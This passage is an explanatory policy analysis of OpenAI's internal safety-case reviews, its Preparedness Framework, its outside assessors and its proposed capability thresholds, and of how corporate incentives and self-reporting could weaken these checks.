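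A standard can also be too strict. In the worked model, a standard that required 400 of safety spending would bring a benefit of 400, so there would be no net gain. A standard may also leave gaps. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could meet them and still deploy the finished model carelessly.

The most serious objection to OpenAI's version is that the company reviews its own safety cases. IT之家 reports that several senior managers should review each case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of approving a bad case, all three would approve it 12.5% of the time. But they work for the same company and face the same pressure to release models, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

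OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a personal reason to take safety seriously, though it could tempt them to play down an incident. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles its most dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

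OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risk, and called for mandatory national requirements and independent assessment.

The outside assessors who started work with OpenAI in November are a partial answer. Transluce will see some of the documents behind the safety cases. But according to thezvi, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Researchers also complain that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. For now, the assessors can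 criticise a safety case, but OpenAI's managers hold the vetoes.

A company that stops alone also loses ground to competitors that continue. OpenAI's chief executive and president have since proposed requiring every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would therefore need to check the scores as well as the safeguards, or a company could avoid stopping by falsely reporting that its model hadn't reached the threshold.
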